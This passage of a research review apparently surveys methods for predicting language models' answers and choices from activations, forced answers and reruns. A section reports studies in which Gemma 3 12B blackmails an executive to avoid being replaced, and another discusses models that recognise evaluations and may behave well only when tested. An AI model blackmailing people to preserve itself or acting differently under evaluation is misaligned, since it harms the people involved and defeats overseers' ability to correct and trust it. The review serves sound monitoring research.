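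The result was the opposite for Qwen3-8B on ordinary MMLU questions, with an attention probe over all the text so far. The probe for the final answer beat always guessing the most common letter by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat it by 23. The model, task, positions and type of probe all changed together, so the experiments do not show which of them reversed the result.

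This second experiment also gives evidence that the probe predicts the model's own answer, not just the correct one. If a model usually answers exam questions correctly, a probe could score well by detecting the correct answer, with no information about what this particular model will say. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, however, the probe predicted the model's own wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time.

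### Recall questions and reasoning questions

On MMLU-Redux, the attention probe and forced answering were already accurate when the reasoning began, but the monitor could not identify the answer until later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, meaning that the model writes as if it were still working out an answer that can already be read from its activations. On a history question about the phrase "New World Order", for example, the probe gave option B a probability above 90% from the end of the prompt onward. Yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

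On GPQA-Diamond, predictions started much less accurate and improved gradually. At the start of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on about 40% of the questions. The researchers measured how fast each method's accuracy rose during the reasoning and took the difference between the probe's rate and the monitor's. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the harder test the answer became readable from the activations and from the text at nearly the same pace. For GPT-OSS-120B, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227, a weaker contrast between the tests.

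The monitor was told not to solve the question, which held its early accuracy down. A monitor free to work out the answer would probably have predicted many of the easy ones. The attention probes used on GPQA-Diamond were trained on MMLU-Redux and applied without retraining, which may have lowered their accuracy. They averaged 67.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 50.7% for GPT-OSS-120B. But forced answering, which involves no training, showed the same slow rise in accuracy.

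Probes were less accurate on smaller models, as they were on harder questions. When the MMLU-Redux test was repeated on four smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, average probe accuracy was 55% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 64% for 7 billion, 72% for 14 billion and 73% for 32 billion, compared with 88% for DeepSeek-R1 itself. For the smallest model, accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A small model may need to reason through a question that a large one answers from memory. Part of the difference could also come from the probes, since they failed at many layers of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, perhaps because training was unstable.

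### Stopping early

An attention probe also gives a probability for its prediction, and for DeepSeek-R1 these probabilities closely matched how often the predictions were right. A predictor can therefore stop reading once the probability passes a chosen threshold. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses (41%), the probability of the probe's top option was at least 90% at the start of the reasoning and never fell below that, so the probe could have stopped at the end of the prompt.

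Published figures for the tokens saved differ. The paper's abstract gives up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond. Its detailed results give 68% for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux at a threshold of 95%, and nothing in them pairs a saving of 80% with a threshold and an accuracy. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, agrees with the detailed results and has figures for both models:

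| Model and test | Tokens saved | Accuracy as a share of the full run's |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The 68% figure is better supported. The 80% figure may come from a lower threshold, which saves more tokens but causes more mistakes. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, lowering DeepSeek-R1's threshold to 80% saved 50% of tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy.

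The accuracy in the table is the share of questions answered correctly, not the share of the model's answers predicted correctly. The 100.8% means the probe's answers were right slightly more often than the model's own, so the two must have disagreed on some questions. Those disagreements are errors if the goal is to predict what the model will choose.

A probe can also be confident in an answer that the model later abandons. In a question about Python syntax, the probe's confidence in option B rose to 90% after the model had considered each option, so a predictor that stopped there would have predicted B. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, where the syntax differs from Python 2, and it switched to another answer.

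### The sentence that settles the answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the point at which an answer stops changing. They cut each chain of thought after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded p_i, the model's confidence in its preferred answer after sentence i. The gain from each sentence is

Δ_i = p_i − p_(i−1)

and they called the sentence with the largest gain the commitment boundary. For GPT-OSS-20B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The answer therefore tends to arrive in a single jump.

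The position of the jump depended strongly on the model. Gemma 4 26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues concluded that the model family matters more than the difficulty of the task. However, they had left out every chain of thought where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removes most of the easy questions behind the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. Their conclusion seems to contradict Boppana and colleagues, but both findings can hold, because difficulty affects whether a model needs to reason at all, and the model family affects how long it continues after finding its answer.

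Before the boundary, a model forced to answer can assign a high probability to an answer that differs from its final one. GPT-OSS-20B often reached provisional answers that it later dropped, and it gave them an average probability of 0.69. Chains of thought that contained such answers were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer.

To test whether the text after the boundary still affects the answer, the researchers altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it. When they changed 50%, the answer stayed the same in 27% and 72% of runs, respectively. The text after the boundary therefore normally makes no difference to the answer, but enough errors in it can still change the answer.

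This method can locate the boundary only after a run has finished, because the boundary is the largest gain in the complete chain of thought. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained an attention probe to classify each sentence as coming before any answer, during a provisional answer or after the final one. Once the probe detected a final answer, they stopped the reasoning and forced the model to state it. On the competition problems, stopping at the first detection cut GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning tokens by 39% and kept 89% of its accuracy. Waiting for five detections in a row cut tokens by 26% and kept 98%. On logic puzzles, which the probe was not trained on, stopping early cut tokens by only 6%, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

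### Forecasts of real events

Multiple-choice tests restrict the model to a few answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) instead uses open-ended questions about future events, such as where a court would hold a hearing. Its models, Eternis-Forecaster 8B and 32B, read retrieved news passages, reason, and then give an answer and a probability that it is correct.

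The researchers made the 32B model answer without reasoning, ten times per question, and compared the results with ten ordinary runs. Its stated confidence was nearly the same with or without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test set. The forced answer matched the most common answer from the ordinary runs on 67% of the 302 questions. On two other question sets, drawn from different news sources, it matched on 64% and 56%. A full run took 50 to 70 times as much compute as a forced answer.

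Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the forecasts are largely fixed before the reasoning begins. This is only partly true for predicting the model's answers, because on at least a third of the questions its most common answer after reasoning differed from the one predicted beforehand. A single fresh run would not always match the most common answer either, so the 67% agreement should not be judged against 100%. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main test set, but it evidently changed many answers. A small gain in accuracy therefore does not guarantee that a prediction made before the reasoning will hold.

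The predictor can tell in advance which forecasts are least settled. From a single pass at the end of the prompt, the researchers calculated probabilities p_i for up to eight possible answers and measured their spread by the entropy

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

which is 0 when one answer has all the probability. They then split the questions into three equal groups. Where H was lowest, forced answers were correct 54% of the time and reasoned ones 56%. In the middle group the figures were 35% and 39%, and in the highest they were 9% and 13%. A classifier based on this spread and similar signals decided which questions the model should answer immediately. It saved 30–47% of generated tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

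For the 8B model, the researchers also trained probes to predict whether a forecast would be correct. At the end of the prompt, these probes had an AUROC of about 0.76. This was no better than the 0.758 for the confidence the model states after reasoning, but the probes' estimate is available before any reasoning. The probes don't predict what the forecast will be.

### Predicting from the input alone

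Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used a linear probe to predict the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model but was prompted to write a short explanation before its answer. The probe used activations from the last token of the input, at layer 18 of 32. Using separate examples, they set a confidence threshold above which the probe was right at least 90% of the time. Below that threshold, the system let the model run to the end.

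Without the threshold, accuracy varied between datasets, from 88% on a set of school science questions to much lower on medical ones. With the threshold, the probe gave predictions for 37% of questions on average across eight multiple-choice datasets. Across 27 datasets, which also covered tasks such as judging sentiment and checking facts, the system cut passes through the model by 65% on average, while the share of correct answers fell by at most 1.4 percentage points. The saving in arithmetic operations would be smaller, because the whole prompt counts as one pass regardless of its length.

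The same method predicted other behaviour. For 83% of a set of malicious and harmless requests, the probe made a confident prediction of whether the model would refuse, and over 90% of those predictions were correct. When predicting whether the model would abstain on questions that might have no answer, it made confident predictions for 15% of one dataset and 44% of another. When predicting whether the model would express low confidence in its answer, it made a prediction in only about 4% of cases.

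Ashok and May report that the probe was less accurate when the model's output was long. The correlation between output length and accuracy was only about −0.06, so length explained very little in their data. But the explanations were short compared with the outputs of reasoning models, which can run to thousands of tokens, and the experiment does not show how much accuracy would fall at that length.

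Their probes also scored close to chance at predicting whether the model would choose a wrong option. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, had more success with open-ended questions, which a model seldom gets right by luck. They averaged the activations for questions the model answered correctly and for those it answered wrongly, then scored each new question by how far its final activation lay along the direction from the wrong-answer average to the correct-answer average. For six models, directions found on general trivia had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.83 on new trivia and 0.73 to 0.88 on questions about which country a city is in.

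On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the same directions had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.60. They had been learned from trivia and did not transfer to math. Probes trained separately on each dataset, including GSM8K, predicted success reasonably well on new questions of the same kind. A classifier that used only the text of the question beat the probe on new trivia for five of the six models, but it mostly did worse on other subjects. The activations were most useful when the new questions differed from the training examples.

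### When a partial run is enough

These results suggest that predicting the answer at the end of the prompt works when the model would give much the same answer without reasoning, as with recalled facts or a request that obviously fits an available tool. When the answer depends on steps the model has yet to write, the prediction has to come after them.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for this. One pass through a model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence, however long the input. Each generated token allows another pass that builds on the one before. A procedure limited to a fixed number of passes therefore has a maximum accuracy on any task, which the paper calls the task's ceiling.

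One of their tasks is to multiply a long list of elements from a 60-element mathematical group in which the order of multiplication matters. They cite earlier work in complexity theory to put the task's ceiling at the rate expected from guessing. Small models that wrote out the running product solved lists of every length tested, up to 128 elements, but did no better than guessing when the researchers erased the written work.

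The argument also applies to probes, because a partial run that stops at the end of the prompt is a single pass followed by a small classifier. If a model always solves such a problem by reasoning, predicting its answer means solving the problem, and no probe at the end of the prompt can do that better than chance once the list is long enough. The theorem does not give that length for a given model, and a large model may handle many ordinary questions in a single pass.

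On competition mathematics, erasing the chain of thought lowered the accuracy of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters by 52 to 82 percentage points. When He and colleagues kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. A partial run on such problems may therefore have to continue until the answer appears in the text, where a monitor could also read it. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) similarly cut chains of thought at ten points and found that, for nearly all the models tested, the probability of the final answer rose as more of the reasoning remained.

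A question's difficulty is only a rough guide to how much of the reasoning a predictor needs, because one model may recall the answer while another calculates it. The forecasting results show that reasoning can change an answer without improving it. An operator can directly measure how often reasoning changes the answer by making the model answer immediately after the prompt on a sample of inputs and comparing those answers with the ones from full runs.

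## Harmful choices that become readable only late

Random sampling can also lead a model to opposite choices on the same prompt. In a test that gives it the chance to blackmail someone, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, does so in about two-thirds of runs on one unchanged prompt. No probe that reads activations only up to the end of that prompt can predict which runs will end in blackmail.

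### The blackmail scenario

The scenario comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of tests in which models with harmless business goals could read a company's email and send messages. The model plays an assistant called Alex, which learns from the emails that an executive plans to replace it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair.

*Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* tried the scenario on seven smaller models, with 100 runs for each version of the prompt. The temperature was 1.0, so the software drew each token according to the model's own probabilities. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 28% of runs on the standard prompt, more than the other six models. Adding a few lines that allowed every strategy, including the use of personal information, raised the rate to 61%. Adding safety instructions lowered it to 15%.

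The model's reasoning almost always mentions the opportunity for blackmail, so a mention does little to predict what the model will do. A keyword search found talk of leverage or coercion in 95% of Gemma's runs on the standard prompt. When the researcher removed the threat of replacement but kept the conflict between Alex's goals and the company's, 90% of runs still mentioned leverage or coercion, but none ended in blackmail.

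In a follow-up, the same researcher examined Gemma's activations, using a single prompt on which it blackmailed in about 67% of runs.

### What the prompt can and cannot settle

Randomness comes only from sampling tokens, which starts after the prompt, so every run has the same activations at the last prompt token. A probe there must give every run the same score, and at best it can estimate p, the rate of blackmail across runs.

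Suppose a predictor forecasts blackmail with probability s, where s is 1 or 0 if it always makes the same forecast. Since the forecast is unrelated to the later draws, the chance that it is right is

s × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p) ≤ max(p, 1 − p)

With p at 0.67, the best policy is to forecast blackmail every time, which is right in 67% of runs. More training data, a larger probe, or a classifier that reads the prompt's text cannot improve on this. The AUROC is exactly 0.5 because all the scores are tied. An independent rerun also cannot exceed 67% accuracy on average, but an exact replay can.

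The limit depends on how evenly a prompt divides the model's choices. These are the rates for Gemma in *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, with the ceiling that each implies:

| Version of the prompt | Runs with blackmail | Highest possible accuracy before the first draw |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive instructions added | 61% | 61% |
| Standard | 28% | 72% |
| Safety instructions added | 15% | 85% |
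| Threat of replacement only | 1% | 99% |
| Conflicting goals only | 0% | 100% |
| Neither threat nor conflict | 0% | 100% |

A forecaster who knew only these six rates could still reach an AUROC of about 0.89 over all 600 runs by giving each run its prompt's rate as a score, because most of the blackmail happened on the prompts with the highest rates. Within any one prompt, the AUROC would be 0.5. The high AUROCs for tool calls at the end of the prompt are compatible with the ceiling for the same reason. Those examples contained many different requests, and most requests probably lead the model to the same choice nearly every time.

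The ceiling also affects Newcomb's problem. An agent may take one box in some runs and two in others, all from the same prompt. A predictor that forecasts one box with probability s is right about a share s of the one-boxing runs and a share 1 − s of the two-boxing runs. R₁ + R₂ is exactly 1 on that prompt, just short of the 1.001 at which EDT starts to recommend one box. A constant forecast gives the same sum even if it is right 90% of the time, because it is always right about one choice and always wrong about the other.

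### When the choice becomes readable

For the follow-up, the researcher collected 83 runs in which Gemma blackmailed the executive, checked them by hand, and matched them with runs in which it did not. The researcher then extracted the residual stream at all 48 layers and trained a separate linear probe on each.

With so many probes and so few runs, some probes will appear to work by luck. The researcher therefore used a permutation control, which randomly shuffles the "blackmail" and "held back" labels and retrains the probes. Any success on shuffled labels is accidental, so repeated shuffles show how high an AUROC chance alone can produce. The researcher also corrected for having 48 layers to choose from.

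No layer passed this test at the point where Gemma's reasoning first identifies the leverage. The test could still have missed a weak signal. With 83 runs of each kind, a useless probe's AUROC has a standard deviation of about 0.045 across samples, so a true value of 0.55 or even 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance, especially after correcting for 48 layers.

At the end of the reasoning, just before Gemma acted, the AUROC was about 0.74. The signal was detectable from about layer 10 and strongest around layer 19. The researcher concludes that the model settles on its choice during the reasoning, not when it encounters the opportunity.

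An AUROC of 0.74 improves forecasts only slightly on this prompt. Two-thirds of the runs end in blackmail, so forecasting blackmail every time is already 67% accurate. If the probe's scores for the two kinds of run follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold raises accuracy to about 72%. Under the same assumption, accuracy would be about 68% if half the runs ended in blackmail. The forecaster must wait for the whole chain of thought to gain those 5 or so percentage points, and a reading taken so late may not count as a prediction in Newcomb's sense.

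Probes at the end of the reasoning did far better in the tool-call study, where the AUROC was nearly 1. One possible reason for the gap is that Gemma's choice is still partly open when it starts to write its email, and depends on which tokens are sampled after that. The probe may also be too weak, since it had to learn thousands of weights from fewer than 200 runs and saw one token position at a time. A classifier that read the chain of thought would help separate these explanations. For instance, if Gemma has already written that it will threaten the executive, the classifier should predict the choice at least as well as the probe does.

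### Steering the choice

The researcher then tried to change Gemma's behaviour by subtracting the direction that separated blackmail runs from the others. Across three layers, the blackmail rate fell from 67% to between 53% and 60%. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the drop amounts to one or two runs.

Removing the direction from all 48 layers reduced blackmail to zero, but only because the model stopped producing intelligible text. All 15 outputs were streams of unrelated word fragments. Removing a random direction had the same effect in three of five attempts. Counting only blackmail would have made the intervention look successful.

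A different direction worked better. The researcher wrote 20 pairs of sentences that described the same situation in either a desperate or a calm tone, took the difference in activations, and added or subtracted it at layer 16. Steering towards calm reduced blackmail from 67% to 13%, and every output was still coherent. Steering towards desperation raised it to 80%. Each condition had only about 15 runs, so the increase was from 10 runs to 12 and could easily be chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the drop from 10 to 2.

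At twice the strength, calm steering eliminated blackmail and left 73% of outputs coherent, while four random directions of the same size left none coherent. The experiment included no random control at the lower strength, where the clearest result appeared.

The researcher estimates a chance of about 50% that the model's emotional tone controls the choice and the readable direction merely accompanies it. The emotional and readable directions are similar, with a cosine of about 0.75 (1 would mean identical). The researcher applied them at different layers and strengths, which might explain why only one worked. All these results come from one model in one scenario.

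### Whether a response will be safe

In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) found a similar improvement over the course of the reasoning, but with many different prompts. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models whose training in mathematics and science had made them less likely to refuse, and the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. In one example, a model recognised in its chain of thought that a request was illegal and that it shouldn't answer, but answered anyway.

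The researchers took the last-layer activation at the end of each sentence of the reasoning, compressed it to 50 numbers, and trained a linear probe to predict whether the final response would be safe. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of "safe" predictions that were right) with recall (the share of safe responses that the probe found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

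In a 7-billion-parameter model, F1 (on a 0–100 scale) rose almost linearly, from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. The pattern was the same whether the model could reason for 500 tokens or 4,000.

The starting F1 of 50 is weak. About 27% of this model's responses in the main test were safe, so a classifier that always answered "safe" would have a precision of 0.27 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 43. Chan and colleagues instead compare the probe with a baseline that guesses "safe" 27% of the time and scores only 27, which makes the early predictions look more informative than they are.

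Probes trained on partial chains of thought did no better than the probes in this test, so training on complete chains probably doesn't explain the low starting value. Since the requests differed, the rise could reflect both slow improvement in identifying which requests the model tends to refuse and random sampling that gradually settled the borderline ones. Separating the two would require running each request several times.

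The probe also outperformed classifiers that read the chain of thought. For the 7-billion-parameter model with 500 tokens of reasoning, the probe's F1 was 69, compared with 52 for GPT-4.1-nano, a small commercial model given the same task. The advantage was less consistent for a model based on Llama, where the probe had a higher F1 than the best text classifier (58 to 52) but scored lower on a measure that covers all thresholds (54 to 61).

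### Recognising a test

A probe can also score poorly when the prompt does settle the outcome. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) examines whether activations reveal that a model has recognised a test. A model that behaves well only under evaluation could pass its tests and then cause harm in use. Models don't always write down that they have noticed a test, so researchers usually lack a reliable label for training or scoring a probe.

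The team created a label by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its response whenever it believed it was being evaluated. Further training discouraged the model from mentioning the evaluation or the sign in its reasoning. On most datasets, the sign became much more common when the prompt announced an evaluation. It appeared in less than 1% of responses when the prompt ruled one out.

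The researchers built ten linear probes from the original model's activations, then used them to predict whether the retrained model would produce the sign. Just before the reasoning began, the best probe had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, but its scores varied widely between sets. It scored 0.850 on reasoning puzzles and 0.794 on real users' conversations, but only 0.512 and 0.527, about chance, on two sets designed to study evaluation awareness.

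Even the best of these figures needs caution, because every puzzle prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Probing later in the reasoning did not reliably help, as the probes scored near chance on the users' conversations and on one of the two evaluation-awareness sets.

Random sampling cannot explain the low scores, because repeated runs on the same prompt mostly agreed on whether the sign appeared. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately used probes that were not trained on the sign, because they wanted to test methods that would work on a model without one. The result therefore shows that general-purpose probes for evaluation awareness transfer poorly. A probe trained on the retrained model's own past responses, as in the tool-call study, might have predicted the sign much better.

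### Why an agent's failure looks easier to predict

*Goal-Drift Probes* reports much higher figures for a different kind of prediction. Its agent, built on Qwen2.5-7B, worked in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. A linear probe predicted three steps ahead that the agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.989. The probe far outperformed a predictor based on the agent's behaviour, and the result held up on types of task left out of training. On new runs with different random seeds, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91, which is a better guide to how the probe would do on future runs.

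An agent seldom fails at a task by choosing between two open options. It may have already lost track of its goal and started wandering around the house, and its context records those steps. *ARLArena* (2026) found that failed ALFWorld runs often contain long stretches in which the agent moves around but rarely handles objects. Three steps before a failure, the probe may therefore be detecting a problem that has already begun. When the information Gemma could use for blackmail first appears in its context, there is no comparable record of blackmail already under way.

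When researchers choose the moment of prediction by counting back from the failure, its position in the run can also carry information about the ending that a live predictor would not have. *Goal-Drift Probes* partly addresses this by removing everything in the activations that varies linearly with the step number, and the AUROC stayed at 0.939 or above. Nonlinear information about the step number could remain.

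In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the beginning of the run. They used the same model family and size in ALFWorld and tested each probe only on tasks that were not in its training data. Early in the run, the AUROC for eventual failure was 0.815. The studies differ in other ways too, but the lower figure suggests that the 0.989 is partly due to predicting close to the failure.

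The biggest difference from the blackmail case is that the agents faced many tasks, some much harder than others. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these differences in difficulty can raise a predictor's score. In one example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each and solves one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's success rate has an AUROC of 0.9 over the 20 runs and 0.5 within each task, just as with the six blackmail prompts.

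They split the overall AUROC into two parts:

A_pool = w × A_within + (1 − w) × A_cross

A_within compares successes with failures by the same model on the same task, A_cross compares runs that differ in task or model, and w is the share of comparisons that are between runs of the same model on the same task. In the collections examined, w was below 0.0007, so a predictor's ability to tell apart two attempts at the same task had almost no effect on its overall score. One existing monitor predicted failure before the agent had done anything, with an overall AUROC of up to 0.72. Its AUROC within tasks was exactly 0.5, because a model's attempts at the same task are identical until the first random draw.

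Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also trained linear probes on activations from two open models that had each attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. They used activations from after one, three, five and ten turns. The probes' average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Activations could in principle distinguish runs of the same task once the agent is under way, but these probes could hardly do so at those turns.

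These results do not mean that *Goal-Drift Probes* measured only difficulty. Programming tasks are longer and more varied than ALFWorld's, and the signal within tasks grew during runs. For a predictor based on the behaviour of agents built on Llama 3 models, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. The AUROC within tasks was also higher for weaker agents, reaching 0.832 for the weakest of 17 models in another collection. A strong signal is therefore most likely in a small model three steps from failure.

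The AUROC among repeated attempts at the same ALFWorld task would settle the matter. The blackmail probe's 0.74 is already a within-task AUROC, because all of its runs share one prompt. A score based on task difficulty can help an operator choose which tasks to give an agent, but deciding whether to stop a particular run requires a signal that differs between attempts at the same task. In simulations on one of the collections, stopping runs early increased the number of tasks solved within a fixed budget only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

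## Predicting an agent by running it again

A predictor can also run the whole agent a second time and use that run's choice as the forecast. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the second run matches the first, and most of all on whether both use the same random draws.

### What an exact replay needs

In an exact replay, everything that could affect the output is the same in both runs. The copy needs the same weights, stored at the same numerical precision. It also needs every token the agent read, and if the agent uses tools, each call has to return what it returned the first time. The sampling software must start from the same seed, the number used to generate its sequence of pseudorandom draws. The hardware must also round every sum the same way.

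A forecaster can have the weights, the prompt and the seed before the agent starts, but usually not the tool results. If an agent will search the web tomorrow, the results don't exist yet. An exact replay can therefore forecast a choice that depends on a single prompt, or one made in an environment the forecaster controls. For most other agents, it can only re-examine a run that has already ended. If someone edits the input and the copy does something the original did not, the recorded tool results are no longer useful.

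### Why identical prompts diverge at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so the seed doesn't matter and the same prompt should always give the same text. In practice it often doesn't. Horace He and colleagues ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. Their test, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, was published in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. According to *the hidden math bug that makes ai unpredictable*, a commentary on the test, the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

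The differences come from rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A pass through a language model usually contains no addition whose order depends on which of a chip's parallel processors finishes first, according to He and colleagues, whom Willison (2025) quotes in *11th September 2025*. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because these processors finish at unpredictable times.

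They found that the main cause was the load on the server. The number of requests that the server processes in one batch changes with traffic, and the kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on the chip, split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The arithmetic behind one person's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the service. If two candidate tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text then builds on that token.

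He and colleagues fixed this by writing batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and a step that rescales each vector. These kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and with them all 1,000 completions were identical. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the first version reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and that the reduction fell to about 34% after the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built the kernels into it.

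### Deterministic inference in 2026

Both SGLang and vLLM now offer a deterministic mode, but it runs more slowly. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server where one request that needed determinism forced every request in its batch through the slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74%. *LLM-42* suggests that the slowdown may be why people mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

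Several groups have since looked for ways to keep the fast kernels. *LLM-42* generates text at full speed, checks it afterwards and goes back when the check fails. *CoRun* pads batches to a fixed shape, because most fast kernels give a token the same result anywhere in a batch of a given shape. *BlockLock* (2026) also fixes the size and layout of the batch, without changing the kernels. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) fixes only the few batch-dependent values that the software reads when it picks a kernel. On two open models with up to 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

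Other things vary besides batch size. *Vosti* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the same model, configuration, prompt and sampler state to produce bit-identical scores at every output position. Its tests also varied how the server divides a long prompt into chunks, whether it reuses stored work from an earlier request, and whether it reads a token as part of the prompt or generates it. The deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang both produced mismatches. This matters to anyone who restarts an agent from the middle, because the text that the original generated becomes part of the copy's prompt.

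An operator who plans ahead can therefore replay a run exactly with little loss of speed, at least on the systems where researchers have tested these methods. An outsider who resends a prompt to a commercial service can't rely on getting the same text back, because they don't control the batch or the kernels.

### How much one token can change

A rounding difference affects a forecast only if it changes a token and the new token leads to a different choice. In December 2024 Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured how often single tokens have such an effect in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now old. They took one response and went through it token by token. At each position t they listed the tokens w that the model might plausibly have produced instead, generated a batch of fresh continuations from each, and recorded the final answers.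 The distribution of answers at that position is

o_t = Σ_w p(w | earlier tokens) × o_(t,w)

where o_(t,w) is the distribution of answers among continuations that start with w.

For the first 33 tokens of one response, the most likely final answer was the correct one, the actress Robin Tunney. At token 34, the probability concentrated on another actress, Mia Sara, and stayed there. Bigelow and colleagues found such forking tokens in many responses across seven tasks. Some were words that obviously matter, such as a year in a question about the current head of state, but others were punctuation marks or spaces. Scalena and colleagues forced newer reasoning models to answer instead of sampling continuations, and found a similar jump at a single sentence.

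The method needs the probabilities of individual tokens, which some commercial services return, but it doesn't need the model's weights. It also needs many runs. A 100-token response with two plausible tokens at each position and 30 continuations for each token takes 6,000 completions.

### What an independent rerun is worth

An independent rerun uses the same input with fresh draws. Suppose the model picks option A on this input with probability p. Both runs pick A with probability p², and both pick the other option with probability (1 − p)², so the rerun matches the original with probability

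p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.67, the rate of blackmail on Gemma's prompt, a rerun predicts the choice correctly 56% of the time (0.449 + 0.109), compared with 67% for always naming the likelier option. The rerun does worse because it names the less likely option in a third of cases. The gap narrows as the model becomes more consistent. At p = 0.9 the figures are 82% and 90%, and at p = 0.99 they are 98% and 99%.

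A rerun gives no evidence about the original's choice to someone who already knows p. Its random draws are independent of the original's, so the original picks A with probability p whatever the rerun picked. The same holds in Newcomb's problem, where R₁ + R₂ is exactly 1 for a rerun, as it is for any forecast independent of the agent's own draws.

A rerun becomes evidence when p is unknown, because its result says something about p. Suppose a forecaster knows that a prompt is one of the six blackmail prompts listed earlier but has no idea which. Their rates have an average of m = 0.175 and a variance of v = 0.048. If one rerun ends in blackmail, the chance that the original does too becomes

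m + v/m ≈ 45%

If the rerun does not end in blackmail, the chance becomes m − v/(1 − m), or about 12%. When v = 0, both expressions equal m, so the rerun does not change the estimate.

The corresponding sum for Newcomb's problem is R₁ + R₂ = 1 + v/(m(1 − m)). If agents' rates of one-boxing varied as much as these blackmail rates, the sum would be 1.33, well above EDT's threshold of 1.001 for taking one box. Under EDT, the value of a rerun therefore depends on how uncertain the participant is about its own p.

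### How many reruns it takes

A forecaster can estimate p by running the agent many times. For a 95% margin of error of e, the number of reruns is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

The reruns can share one pass over the prompt, since the draws start only after it. For p = 0.67 and the earlier example of 500 prompt tokens and 1,500 generated ones, the costs are:

| Margin of error | Reruns | Compute, in single full runs |
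|---|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | 85 | 64 |
| ±5 percentage points | 340 | 255 |
| ±1 percentage point | 8,494 | 6,371 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Finding out which option is more likely takes fewer runs than measuring p. At p = 0.67, a forecaster who predicts the majority choice from 5 reruns is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises to 63% with 11 reruns and about 66% with 25, close to the maximum of 67%.

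Rare choices need the most runs. If an agent never picks an option in n reruns, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. Gemma never blackmailed anyone in 100 runs on each of two prompts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 3% on each prompt.

### Rerunning from the middle of a run

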